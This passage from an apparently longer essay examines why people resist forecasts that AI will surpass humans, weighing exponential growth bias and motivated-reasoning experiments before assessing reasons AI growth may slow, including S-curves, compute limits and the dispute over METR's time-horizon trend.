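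Miscalculation may not have been the only cause of the error. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. If politics can lower people's estimates of growth, wishes might too. The data don't settle whether wishes had this effect, because conservatives also gave higher figures than liberals for the early days, and someone who simply wanted the virus to be a small problem would have no reason to do that.

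### AI and the early weeks of COVID-19

People who think the public is too relaxed about AI can also point to March 2020, when American Covid infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000. Anyone who judged the danger by the count at the start of the month was badly wrong by the end. Two years earlier, Meikle had made the same point with an imaginary disease that starts with one person and doubles daily. After 27 days, less than 1% of the world has it, and a week later everyone does.

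O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. Using data for 2019–2025, they calculate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, models would become more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. Someone who assumed that the gain from the first seven months would repeat every seven months would expect them to become only about 11 times as capable.

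Epidemics do level off. If American cases had gone on doubling every three days from 200,000 at the end of March, the entire population would have caught the virus by early May. Growth slowed long before that, partly because people kept away from one another. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* imitated the epidemic its participants had lived through by using simulated viruses whose growth slowed steadily, from 100% a day at the start to between 22% and 29% by the end.

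So people who dismissed the virus in early March were wrong, and so was anyone who expected March's growth to continue into May. The comparison is a fair warning against judging AI by how little it could do a few years ago, but it can't be used to predict how long AI's growth will last. Virus cases can't exceed the population, but nobody knows where the equivalent limit for AI is, or whether it is above or below human ability. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

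### When the total is already on the screen

Exponential growth bias can explain why someone who thinks AI is improving by 50% a year expects humans to stay ahead. It doesn't directly explain why the same person would disagree after reading the correct total, or why people in Study 4 agreed more about chimpanzees than about humans.

Misjudging compound growth could contribute indirectly, by distorting the growth rate that people give. Someone might think that computers are 1,000 times behind humans and will catch up in about 50 years, which takes growth of roughly 15% a year. If they ignore compounding, they will calculate that it takes about 2,000% a year, and every rate will seem too slow in a survey that offers rates up to 250%. They choose the top rate and then read that computers will be unimaginably far ahead, which they never believed. They disagree because their answer misrepresented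 their opinion, and they would be right to take that answer back.

A surprising total may also lead people to distrust the calculation. The typical guess for 40 years of 50% growth was too low by a factor of about 80,000. The correct figure must therefore look like a mistake or a trick to many people, especially if they are as overconfident as Levy and Tasoff found people to be. Some wariness is sensible, since published sums about doubling can be wrong, as was the one about pennies in the University of Kansas news item.

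If this distrust were strong, people in the human group of Study 4 who chose high growth rates should have agreed less than the rest, because their totals were further from what intuition would suggest. They didn't agree less, but greater enthusiasm for computers could have masked the effect. Distrust therefore remains possible, but there is little evidence for it.

Misjudgment of compound growth would be easy to correct with the method that worked for Lammers and colleagues. Ten years of 50% growth multiply a quantity by about 58, which anyone can check on a phone. Fifty years multiply it by 58 five times, or roughly the 638 million in the standard example. Someone who follows these steps and still rejects the conclusion that AI will surpass humans must doubt something other than the arithmetic.

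## Evidence that wishes and threats shape beliefs about AI

People who have checked the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that AI will surpass humans may have a good reason, or they may just dislike it. Psychologists have a fairly detailed theory of how dislike could affect a belief, and several experiments have looked for the effect in people's views of AI. Few of them measured how capable people expect AI to become. Most measured how well people think AI performs now or whether they approve of it, and someone can disapprove of AI precisely because they expect it to become very capable.

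### How a wish can affect a belief

Kunda argues that wishes affect beliefs mainly by influencing which facts people remember. Students who want to believe they will do well may remember their successes better than their failures, and may invent theories about why their personality suits academic work. Their belief can be biased even if every success they remember is real, because they didn't look for failures.

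In the same way, someone who wants humans to stay ahead of machines might remember a chatbot's silly mistake and the flying cars that never arrived. Someone who hopes AI will cure a relative's illness might remember how suddenly computers began to beat the best Go players. Both would be recalling true and relevant facts, so neither would feel biased.

Wishes can also affect how much evidence people demand. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), according to the blog Decision Science News, Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning. People who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In another experiment, people tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who believed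 that an unchanged strip meant an enzyme deficiency waited longer before accepting the result than those who believed it meant good health.

Demanding more proof of a surprising claim can be reasonable. A doctor who gets a test result that contradicts ten earlier ones should repeat the test, whichever result she was hoping for. Even in the saliva experiment, people may have doubted bad results partly because they were surprising, since most people are healthy. The demand for more evidence is motivated only if it depends on how unwelcome the claim is, and not just on how surprising it is. The claim that computers will be 638,000 times more intelligent than humans is both surprising and unwelcome.

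People can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. Wishes should therefore have little influence on beliefs about questions with clear answers, such as whether a computer has ever beaten a chess champion, and much more influence on beliefs about the state of AI in fifty years, because a person can find respectable support for almost any view about that.

Wanting to be accurate can reduce the bias. Kunda describes experiments in which people judged others more carefully only if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to defend their judgments. Wanting to be accurate also helps only people who know a better method. Someone who doesn't know how to compound a growth rate won't learn by trying to be accurate, which may be why Levy and Tasoff found so much exponential growth bias among people they had paid for accuracy.

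### What people might not want to believe

Meikle mentions several things people might dislike about AI surpassing humans. Each would lead them to resist a different claim, so saying only that they don't want it to happen is too vague.

People who value human distinctiveness should mind a machine that writes good poetry even if it takes nobody's job, while those worried about their livelihood might not care. Meikle points out that 3.5 million Americans drove trucks, taxis and buses for a living, and they had a reason to hope that self-driving vehicles would fail. Someone who cares about autonomy might object to machines making decisions for them, however good the decisions were. Fear of catastrophe has the least predictable effect on belief, because a person who can't bear the thought of an uncontrollable AI could deny that AI will ever be so capable, or could accept that it will and insist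 that it will be safe.

An experiment that threatens people's jobs is therefore weak evidence about whether they resist the idea of machine superiority itself. Meikle combined several of these threats in the last two studies of his dissertation.

### The same claims with good and bad consequences

For Study 5, Meikle recruited 639 Americans on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them four claims about the future. A neutral group saw only the claims. The other two groups saw the same claims with a welcome or an unwelcome consequence added:

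| Claim | Welcome consequence | Unwelcome consequence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, computers and robots can do most tasks that humans do today | People have the freedom to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
| By 2040, the only cars on the road are self-driving | People can sleep, eat or watch films in their cars | Humans may no longer drive |
| By 2080, computers are far more capable than humans in every way | Computers can solve problems such as world hunger | Computers can govern humans |
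| By 2080, robots have meaningful relationships with humans | Lonely people have companions | Robot friends partly replace human friends |

Before rating each statement from 1 to 7, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it were true. Average agreement was 4.16 in the neutral group, 4.15 in the welcome group and 3.66 in the unwelcome group. The neutral and unwelcome groups differed by 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would agree more than a random member of the unwelcome group about 61% of the time.

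This is a better test of the effect of wishes than the comparison with chimpanzees, because the machines are the same in all three groups. But adding a consequence can also make a statement less probable. "Computers will do most tasks and cause mass unemployment" can't be more probable than "computers will do most tasks", which it entails. If participants were judging probability, both the welcome and the unwelcome additions should have reduced agreement, or at least not raised it. The welcome additions barely reduced it, so the fall in the unwelcome group can't have come merely from making the statements longer and more specific.

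The gap could still have come from how likely each consequence seemed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will do most human tasks by 2060. If that happens, they are 95% sure that people will have more freedom, but only 60% sure that there will be mass unemployment, because past economies found new work for people whose jobs disappeared. They should then give the welcome statement a probability of 47.5% and the unwelcome one 30%, a large gap that doesn't depend on their wishes.

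This explanation could apply to some of the pairs in the table. Being able to sleep in a self-driving car follows almost automatically from having one, while government by computers would require the big further step of humans giving up power or losing it. But ending world hunger is a big step too, so the unwelcome consequences were not obviously less likely overall. Meikle didn't ask participants how likely they thought each consequence would be if the claim were true.

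Wishes might also have affected the welcome group. People in it may have thought the longer statements slightly less probable but liked them more, so that the two effects cancelled out. Hope would then have raised agreement in this group, while dislike lowered it in the other. The averages fit this explanation as well as they fit one in which only threats matter.

A simpler explanation may be that people who have just written a paragraph about how awful it would be for computers to govern humans choose "disagree" to object to the idea. Their answers would then reflect disapproval rather than belief.

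Participants rated each statement as a whole. Someone who doubts that computers will govern should therefore disagree with the unwelcome statement, even if they are certain that computers will be far more capable than humans by 2080. So Study 5 gives reasonable evidence that people resist unpleasant futures involving AI, but much weaker evidence that unpleasantness makes them doubt what AI will be able to do.

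### Helping and replacing

Meikle made the contrast stronger in Study 6, with 909 participants. They first wrote for three minutes about a hobby they didn't have enough time for. Half then read that computers and robots would soon be helping humans with 50,000 of the 125 million jobs in the United States, and the other half read that computers and robots would soon be replacing humans in those jobs. Participants also read that the number would keep rising each year, by 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50%, depending on their group.

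Participants next imagined a world in which technology gave them either complete autonomy or none, and wrote for three minutes about its good or bad consequences. Finally, they rated how much they agreed with a statement about the future. In the desirable version, computers would help humans do essentially all jobs, creating abundance and leaving people free to pursue their hobbies. In the undesirable version, computers would replace humans in essentially all jobs, creating poverty and leaving people without that freedom. Average agreement was 4.09 for the desirable version and 3.48 for the undesirable one, a standardised difference of 0.34.

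Meikle attributes this to motivated reasoning, but "help" is a much weaker claim than "replace." A computer can help a nurse by taking over some of her paperwork, but it would have to do everything she does to replace her. Many office workers in 2018 could have said that computers were already helping them. Judging only by the machines' abilities, even a person with no preference between the two futures should therefore agree more with the desirable version.

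Study 6 also had no neutral group, so the gap of 0.61 points could come from people resisting the bad future, from people too readily believing in the good one, or from both.

Average agreement fell as growth got faster, from 3.99 when the number of jobs rose by a fixed amount each year to 3.76 when it rose by 10% and 3.63 when it rose by 50%. Meikle had predicted that people would be less willing to accept the consequences of faster growth. But the statements also gave different dates for the end result, which were 4516, 2101 and 2055 respectively. A change that happens by 2055 and lasts will also have happened by 4516, so people should have found the later dates easier to accept regardless of the growth rate.

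The date mattered surprisingly little. An extra 2,461 years raised average agreement by only 0.36 points, not much more than half the effect of swapping the bad future for the good one. Participants seem to have reacted mostly to the world the statement described, and probably weren't considering how likely computers were to get that far by that year. They also can't have checked the arithmetic very closely, because at 50% growth a year, computers would go from doing 50,000 jobs to all 125 million by 2038, 17 years before the date in the statement.

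Meikle also expected fast growth to reduce agreement more when the consequences were bad, but he found no clear sign of this (p = .282). If people had been protecting their own livelihoods, the bad future should have bothered them much less when it was 2,500 years away, in 4516, because they won't live to see it. But each of the six groups had only about 150 people, so Study 6 could easily have missed a moderate difference.

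### Reading the same numbers about humans and AI

Wishes are easier to detect when a question has a correct answer. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave German adults small tables of results and asked which of two systems performed better. In one table, 348 people were satisfied with how one office had handled their parking permit application and 98 were dissatisfied. For another office, the figures were 202 and 41. The first office had more satisfied customers, but the second performed better, because 83% of its customers were satisfied, compared with 78% at the first.

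Some participants saw neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Others saw the same numbers with one row labelled as the work of human clerks and the other as the work of AI. Hemesath and Tepe varied which row had the better record, so the correct answer was sometimes the AI and sometimes the clerks. They had already measured participants' attitudes towards AI with a questionnaire. The parking study had 1,692 participants, and another 2,464 people evaluated self-driving cars and an AI that predicted whether prisoners would reoffend.

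People's attitudes towards AI made no difference to their answers about the parking table when it had neutral labels, but made a large difference when it had human and AI labels. Compared with people who saw neutral labels, those who saw the human and AI labels were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer if their attitudes strongly favoured it, and more than 20 points less likely if their attitudes strongly opposed it. The effect was similar for self-driving cars. For predictions about prisoners, an unwelcome result made people less accurate, but a welcome one didn't make them more accurate.

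Wanting the government to regulate AI more strictly had much less effect. It made a clear difference only for the predictions about prisoners, where people were up to 15 points less likely to choose the right answer when that answer didn't suit their view. General feelings about AI seem to matter more than political opinions about it.

This is the best evidence in this area that attitudes affect how people judge AI, because the neutral labels show how people read the same numbers when AI isn't involved. But it concerns judgments of AI's present performance and doesn't directly measure how capable people expect AI to become. The bias also worked in both directions, as people who liked AI tended to misread the table in its favour when humans had the better record.

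Even here, wishes may not be the cause. The questionnaire covered feelings, such as finding AI exciting or sinister, and beliefs, such as whether AI makes many errors. Someone who believes AI makes many errors and can't work out the percentages has a sensible reason to guess that the humans did better. Guessing must have been common, because only 52% of answers in the parking study were correct, and a coin toss would have given 50%.

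Hemesath and Tepe also raise the possibility that people treat the table as a report from a source that could be wrong, and give it less weight when it contradicts what they already believe. Up to a point, that is Bayesian updating. This explanation is most plausible for the cars, because participants had to say which type was more reliable and could reasonably draw on other things they knew. In the parking study, they only had to say which service people had rated better, which the table alone showed. The effect was about as strong there, so distrust of the source is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

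### Art, human nature and moral opposition

In four experiments reported in Hedrih (2023), *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, people liked the same artwork less, and found it less creative and less awe-inspiring, when they believed AI had made it. The effect was stronger among people who thought only humans can be creative.

That could just be consistency, though it looks like people defending something special about humans. Anyone who sincerely believes that machines can't be creative has to say that a machine's picture isn't creative, however good it looks. People may also value the effort and experience behind a painting, as they do when they prefer an original to a perfect copy. These judgments of art don't show what people expect AI to be able to do, since someone could think a picture worthless because a machine made it and still expect machines to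 paint better than anyone alive.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied whether people change their idea of what it means to be human when machines improve. Their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology divides human traits into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think it lacks, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the main experiment, as described by Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human.

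In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in all, Santoro and Monin repeatedly found that those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seem to lack, but didn't give lower ratings to logic or language. They ran the experiments in the months before ChatGPT made such systems widely familiar.

The participants rated the importance of traits, not what AI could do, so they could have accepted every claim in the article. But a change in what people value could affect whether they agree that machines will surpass humans. Someone who decides that being human is mainly about humour and relationships may start to take "more intelligent than humans" to mean "better at humour and relationships". They would then find the claim harder to accept, even if they expected computers to do all the same things as before. If they change the meaning every time machines master something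 new, no amount of progress will persuade them. But they needn't feel threatened to do this. Reading about machines draws attention to what machines lack, just as reading about chimpanzees might make someone think of language.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, examines people's approval of AI. In two studies covering four uses of AI, most participants didn't oppose them. Most of those who did said they would still be opposed even if AI proved beneficial. Attitudes towards the four uses also tended to correlate, as if they came from a single moral view. The researchers conclude that opposition to AI often starts with a moral intuition, and that people find reasons for it afterwards.

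The statistics don't establish that order. Someone with carefully considered reasons to distrust the companies that make AI would also oppose several uses of it at once. Holding a moral view regardless of the benefits isn't necessarily a mistake, either. People who oppose torture don't usually change their minds when they hear that it works. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that such a stance on AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

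People can oppose AI on moral grounds whatever they believe about its abilities, even if they expect it to far exceed humans. Moral opposition would help explain why people resist the conclusion that AI will surpass humans only if opponents went on to look for practical objections, such as that AI doesn't really work, and came to believe them.

### Expecting other people to lose their jobs

Meikle also cites a Gallup poll from early 2018. About three-quarters of Americans were optimistic about what AI would do for their own lives, and nearly as many expected it to destroy more jobs than it created, but most thought their own jobs were safe. He considers this further evidence of motivated reasoning. It resembles older findings that people think they are less likely than their peers to become victims of crime.

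This pattern can arise without bias. Suppose ten workers expect AI to eliminate three of their ten jobs but have no idea which three. Each should put the risk to their own job at 30%, and so should say no if a pollster asks whether they expect to lose it. Three will turn out to be wrong, though none reasoned badly. In a study that Meikle cites, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Even if all of those jobs disappeared, most workers would be right to say that theirs was safe.

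Asking workers for percentages would reveal a bias that a yes-or-no question can't. If ten workers expect three of their jobs to go, but each puts their own risk at 10%, their answers add up to only one lost job. As a group, they are either too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about everyone else, though nobody can tell which individuals are wrong. To test for this bias, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample of workers to estimate both their own risk and the share of all the workers' jobs that will be lost over the same period.

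Even then, wishful thinking might not be the cause. People know the awkward parts of their own work, such as calming down an angry customer, but often see only the routine parts of other people's, so they could easily conclude that other jobs are simpler to automate. Someone who hated their job and wanted to be replaced could make the same mistake.

People can also be optimistic about their own lives but pessimistic about employment. Someone who expects to keep their job, or is about to retire, can look forward to better medicine while expecting many others to be out of work.

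### Money, hope and dread

People who expect rapid progress have motives too. A company that sells AI can raise money more easily if investors think it will soon transform the economy. Researchers gain status if their field turns out to be the most important in the world. People who are ill, poor, or tired of their work may hope that the predictions are true. Selective memory and uneven standards of proof should affect all these people in the same way, so someone who longs for a cure may ask few questions about a graph that shows rapid AI progress.

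Meikle acknowledges that AI experts may be too optimistic because many of them work on the problems they are making predictions about. But in his own comparison, the experts' median dates for human-level AI were no earlier than those of laypeople. The comparison isn't very good, however, because the experts had answered between four and eight years before the laypeople.

The best evidence that enthusiasm distorts judgment comes from Hemesath and Tepe, whose pro-AI participants misread results in AI's favour. In Study 5, however, raising hopes of an end to world hunger and similar benefits did not visibly change average agreement. None of these experiments set out to recruit people with a fortune or a career at stake, the people whose motives critics of AI forecasts usually have in mind.

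Fear can make a catastrophe seem more likely, even though hardly anyone wants one. This doesn't fit so neatly with Meikle's theory, which predicts that people will play down what they fear. A parent whose child is late home may become convinced that there has been an accident, though it is the last thing they want. Someone who is terrified of AI may likewise notice every alarming result, forget the reassuring ones, and overestimate what AI will be able to do.

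Some people who warn about AI also have a reason to want their warnings to be right, even if they dread the outcome, because warnings can attract readers, donations and prestige.

Fear can also affect beliefs when people mistake a reason to prepare for evidence. Meikle argues that warning people of a drastic change that never comes does far less harm than leaving them unprepared for one that does. If he is right, people should prepare for powerful AI even if they think it fairly unlikely. But the harm of being unprepared is not evidence that powerful AI is coming, so it shouldn't make anyone think it more likely.

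In Study 5, threats lowered agreement on average, which suggests that people more often played down the threat than became alarmed, though some may have moved the other way. The threats, such as losing the right to drive, were also fairly mild, and none of the statements mentioned human extinction.

### A motive for every position

Pride, money, hope and fear can supply a motive for any view of AI. Critics can accuse sceptics of protecting their self-esteem, enthusiasts of protecting their investments, people who worry about catastrophe of liking to feel important, and moderates of wanting to look sensible. Finding a motive is no evidence of why someone holds a view if it would have been just as easy to find one for the opposite view.

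Meikle suggests that experts may give too late a date for human-level AI because they know the obstacles so well, or too early a date because they want to succeed. Either could be true, but together the two explanations fit any date an expert might give.

The critics of the 1970s made the opposite complaint, that one could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without motives. As Kunda recounts, some theorists concluded that experiments might never settle the dispute. She thought it had lasted so long because researchers had paid too little attention to how motives affect thinking. Researchers can test whether a wish changes what people remember or when they stop looking for evidence, as Ditto and Lopez did when they counted cards. The experiments on AI have mostly recorded people's final answers, which is one reason they leave so much room for other explanations.

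The objection rules out inferring someone's motive from their opinion, but it is much weaker against an experiment that randomly assigns what people see. Without having to guess why a particular person distrusted AI, Hemesath and Tepe showed that people's attitudes towards AI affected their reading of a parking table only when the table mentioned AI, and that this happened to people on both sides. It remains unclear how much of the effect came from wishes and how much from earlier beliefs.

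Anyone who uses these results to dismiss sceptics has to discount enthusiasts too, which leaves only the reasons each side can give. People who accept today's growth rate but reject the conclusion that AI will surpass humans mainly argue that growth may slow, and we can examine that argument without knowing what anyone hopes.

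## Reasons to doubt that growth will stay constant

Nothing grows by 50% a year forever, so people are right to doubt that AI will. But AI may surpass humans even if its growth slows.

### How much slowing would keep humans ahead

In the standard example, computers have 50 years to close a 1,000-fold gap with humans. The break-even annual growth rate, g, is the rate at which (1 + g)^50 = 1,000, or about 14.8%. Someone who accepts the starting figures but denies that computers will overtake humans within 50 years must expect growth to average less than this.

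Fast early growth makes it harder for computers to stay behind humans for the full 50 years. If computers improve by 50% a year for another ten years, growth over the remaining 40 has to average less than 7.4% a year for them to still be behind at the end. If the 50% rate lasts 17 years, they will have caught up already.

The break-even rate also depends heavily on how far behind computers are now. It is 9.6% if humans lead by a factor of 100, but 31.8% if they lead by a factor of a million. People who think AI is still very far behind therefore need to assume much less slowing to conclude that humans will stay ahead.

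Growth may well fade gradually rather than drop overnight. Forecasters often represent this with a damped trend, in which the growth rate shrinks by a fixed proportion each year. The calculation is easier with logarithmic growth rates, because they add up from year to year. Growth of 50% is a logarithmic rate of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the rate starts at r and each year's rate is a fraction φ of the last, a quantity grows over T years by a factor of

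exp[r(1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ)]

Computers catch up when this factor reaches 1,000. These are the results for the standard example:

| Yearly fall in the logarithmic growth rate | Result after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | Computers 638,000 times ahead |
| 1% | Computers 9,000 times ahead |
| 2% | Computers 400 times ahead |
| 3% | Computers 39 times ahead |
| 4% | Computers 7 times ahead |
| 5% | Computers 1.8 times ahead |
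| 5.5% | Roughly level |
| 6% | Humans 1.6 times ahead |
| 10% | Humans 18 times ahead |

A fall of 1% a year would be hard to notice, since computers would still be improving by about 44% a year after a decade. But it would remove more than 98% of their final lead, so anyone who expects even slight slowing should reject the figure of 600,000.

To keep computers from overtaking humans by the end of the period, the logarithmic growth rate would have to fall by about 5.5% a year, halving roughly every 12 years. Yearly growth would be about 23% after 12 years and below 3% by the end. Computers would still move slightly ahead soon afterwards. To keep humans ahead permanently, the rate would have to fall by about 5.9% a year or more.

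### Uncertainty about the rate

Uncertainty about how fast AI will improve over the next 50 years is a common objection, but it is as much a reason to expect growth above 50% a year as below it. Suppose average growth is equally likely to be above or below 50%. Computers overtake humans if growth is anything above 14.8%, so the chance that they overtake is more than half. Greater uncertainty alone can't bring that chance below half. That would take a reason to expect slower growth rather than faster.

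Uncertainty about growth also raises the average outcome. If growth is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, computers end up either 70 times or 1.4 billion times ahead. The average of these is about 700 million, over a thousand times the figure if growth were certain to be 50%.

Random variation has a similar effect. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate varies from year to year around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of K, and a forecaster estimates the average from m years of data. The error in the logarithm of total growth after T years then has a standard deviation of

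K√(T + T²/m)

The T term comes from good and bad luck in future years, which partly cancels out. The T²/m term comes from misjudging average growth, an error that repeats every year. With seven years of data and a K of 0.3, growth would fall between 11% and 102% in about two years out of three. A 50-year forecast could be off by a factor of 140,000 in either direction, so the exact figure in the standard example is useless. But the chance that computers would fail to overtake humans is still less than 2%.

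That calculation assumes a fixed average, which many doubters deny. Whether a past average is a good guide to the future depends partly on how well such forecasts have worked for other technologies. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, reviewed the research on technological forecasting. Short-term forecasts generally did better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones. He also cites Nagy and colleagues (2013), who found that a simple exponential trend often describes a technology's progress surprisingly well. But he warns that it isn't always easy to identify the right measure of progress or what drives it. This record gives good support for extrapolating AI's progress over a few years, but much less for extrapolating it over fifty.

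### Ceilings

The most popular reason to expect slowing is that growth in the real world follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, give the usual formula:

L(t) = a₀ + A / (1 + exp(−(t − M) / W))

Here a₀ is the starting level, A is the height of the ceiling above it, M is the date of the inflection point, and W sets how long the rise takes. At the inflection point, the curve is halfway to the ceiling and rising fastest.

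An S-curve keeps humans ahead for good only if its ceiling is below human ability, and the fact that all growth ends eventually doesn't show that the ceiling is that low. If AI followed an S-curve that started at 50% a year and levelled off at twice the human level, it would catch up with humans after 18.7 years, instead of the 17 it would take at constant growth.

Today's AI methods might stall below human level even if other machines could surpass it. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and it would be an odd coincidence if the limit for all machines lay just below what evolution happened to reach. But a particular technology can have a much lower limit than physics sets, as propellers did for aircraft speed.

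When one technology reaches its limit, another may take over. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved, reached a limit and gave way to something better, so the record kept rising for decades after propellers had reached theirs. It eventually stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because, according to Alexander, nobody had enough economic reason to go further. People looking only at the physics would miss that kind of limit.

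Jin and colleagues think AI has developed in the same way, as a series of stacked S-curves. They fitted such a series to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked it against counts of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave was rising fastest around 2024 and that deep learning will decline around 2035–2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough.

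This forecast is weak evidence about AI's abilities, because Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers. Companies could release fewer systems each year while making each one much better than the last. The forecast also leaves out new breakthroughs, although their own account of AI's history depends on them. Anyone who uses the forecast to argue that AI won't surpass humans also needs a reason to think that the next wave of breakthroughs won't come or will be too small.

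### Compute, money and harder problems

Shortages of particular inputs are a more specific reason for doubt than a general appeal to S-curves. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. At one doubling every six months, it quadruples each year. If a dollar buys 61% more computing power each year, in line with the transistor prices that Meikle took from Kurzweil, spending on a training run has to rise about 2.5-fold a year to keep up. A run that cost $100 million would cost roughly $900 billion ten years later. Companies can't keep increasing their spending at that rate for long, and they would also need enough electricity and new data.

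But AI would still improve if spending stopped growing, because chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would find better algorithms. Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that in several areas better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to performance as better hardware. If the same proportions held in the standard example and hardware stopped improving, a third to a half of the logarithmic growth rate would remain. Computers would then improve by 14.5–22.5% a year, compared with a break-even rate of 14.8%. If hardware's contribution only halved, they would improve by 31–36% a year.

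Hardware limits alone could keep humans ahead in the standard example, but only if hardware practically stopped improving and algorithms contributed as little as Grace's lower figure. If hardware stalled, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since, as Brundage points out, faster hardware lets researchers try more ideas.

Progress may also slow because the easy discoveries come first. Computers that improve by 50% a year double their ability every 1.7 years and need ten doublings to close a thousandfold gap. If each doubling took about 22% longer than the one before, the tenth would take roughly ten years and all ten would take about 50.

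Growth could instead speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, computers would catch up with humans in about 11 years. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which effect will dominate. In the AI Futures group's forecasting model, for example, changing one assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.

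### The dispute over METR's trend

METR's own measurements are at the centre of the debate about whether AI has begun to slow. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays experienced people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times, and fits this formula to the results:

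p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Growth looks like it is accelerating, but the choice of tasks affects the estimates. With the old tasks, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days.

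Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits the data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025, and its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

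That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to logarithms, so that a given percentage error counts equally for every model. A ten-minute error is small for a model with a 173-minute horizon but large for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore score well by matching the last few models, even if it fits the first few years of the trend badly. The S-curve also had an extra parameter to adjust.

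METR doesn't use an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its measurements, explains that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

One can check the S-curve against later results. An S-curve that starts near zero reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025. On the old tasks, METR measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released shortly before that date, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released shortly after, so the ceiling must have been near 200 minutes. METR had already measured 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include. That measurement alone didn't refute their curve, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268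 minutes.

The next measurement fit the S-curve much worse. In February 2026, less than two weeks after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Recent models' horizons are up to 55% longer on the revised tasks, which might raise the S-curve's ceiling to about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon was still more than twice that. Alexander lists the S-curve among several forecasts in which a trend flattens too soon, including official projections of solar power and birth rates. He picked those examples because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are right.

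Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The product can keep growing for a while after the first curve has slowed. They estimated that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there were another advance as important as reasoning.

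This model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best AI models. Ge and colleagues presented their model as an alternative to continued exponential growth and considered both plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says the paper does not attempt a rigorous forecast.

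### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length, including some the model completes and some it fails. But METR has only about 230 tasks, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 would take eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR relies on estimates because nobody has timed a person completing them.

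Those estimates are rough. METR's statistician calculates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, for the same reason that the top scorers in an exam probably had some luck. This tends to inflate the estimated horizons of the best models.

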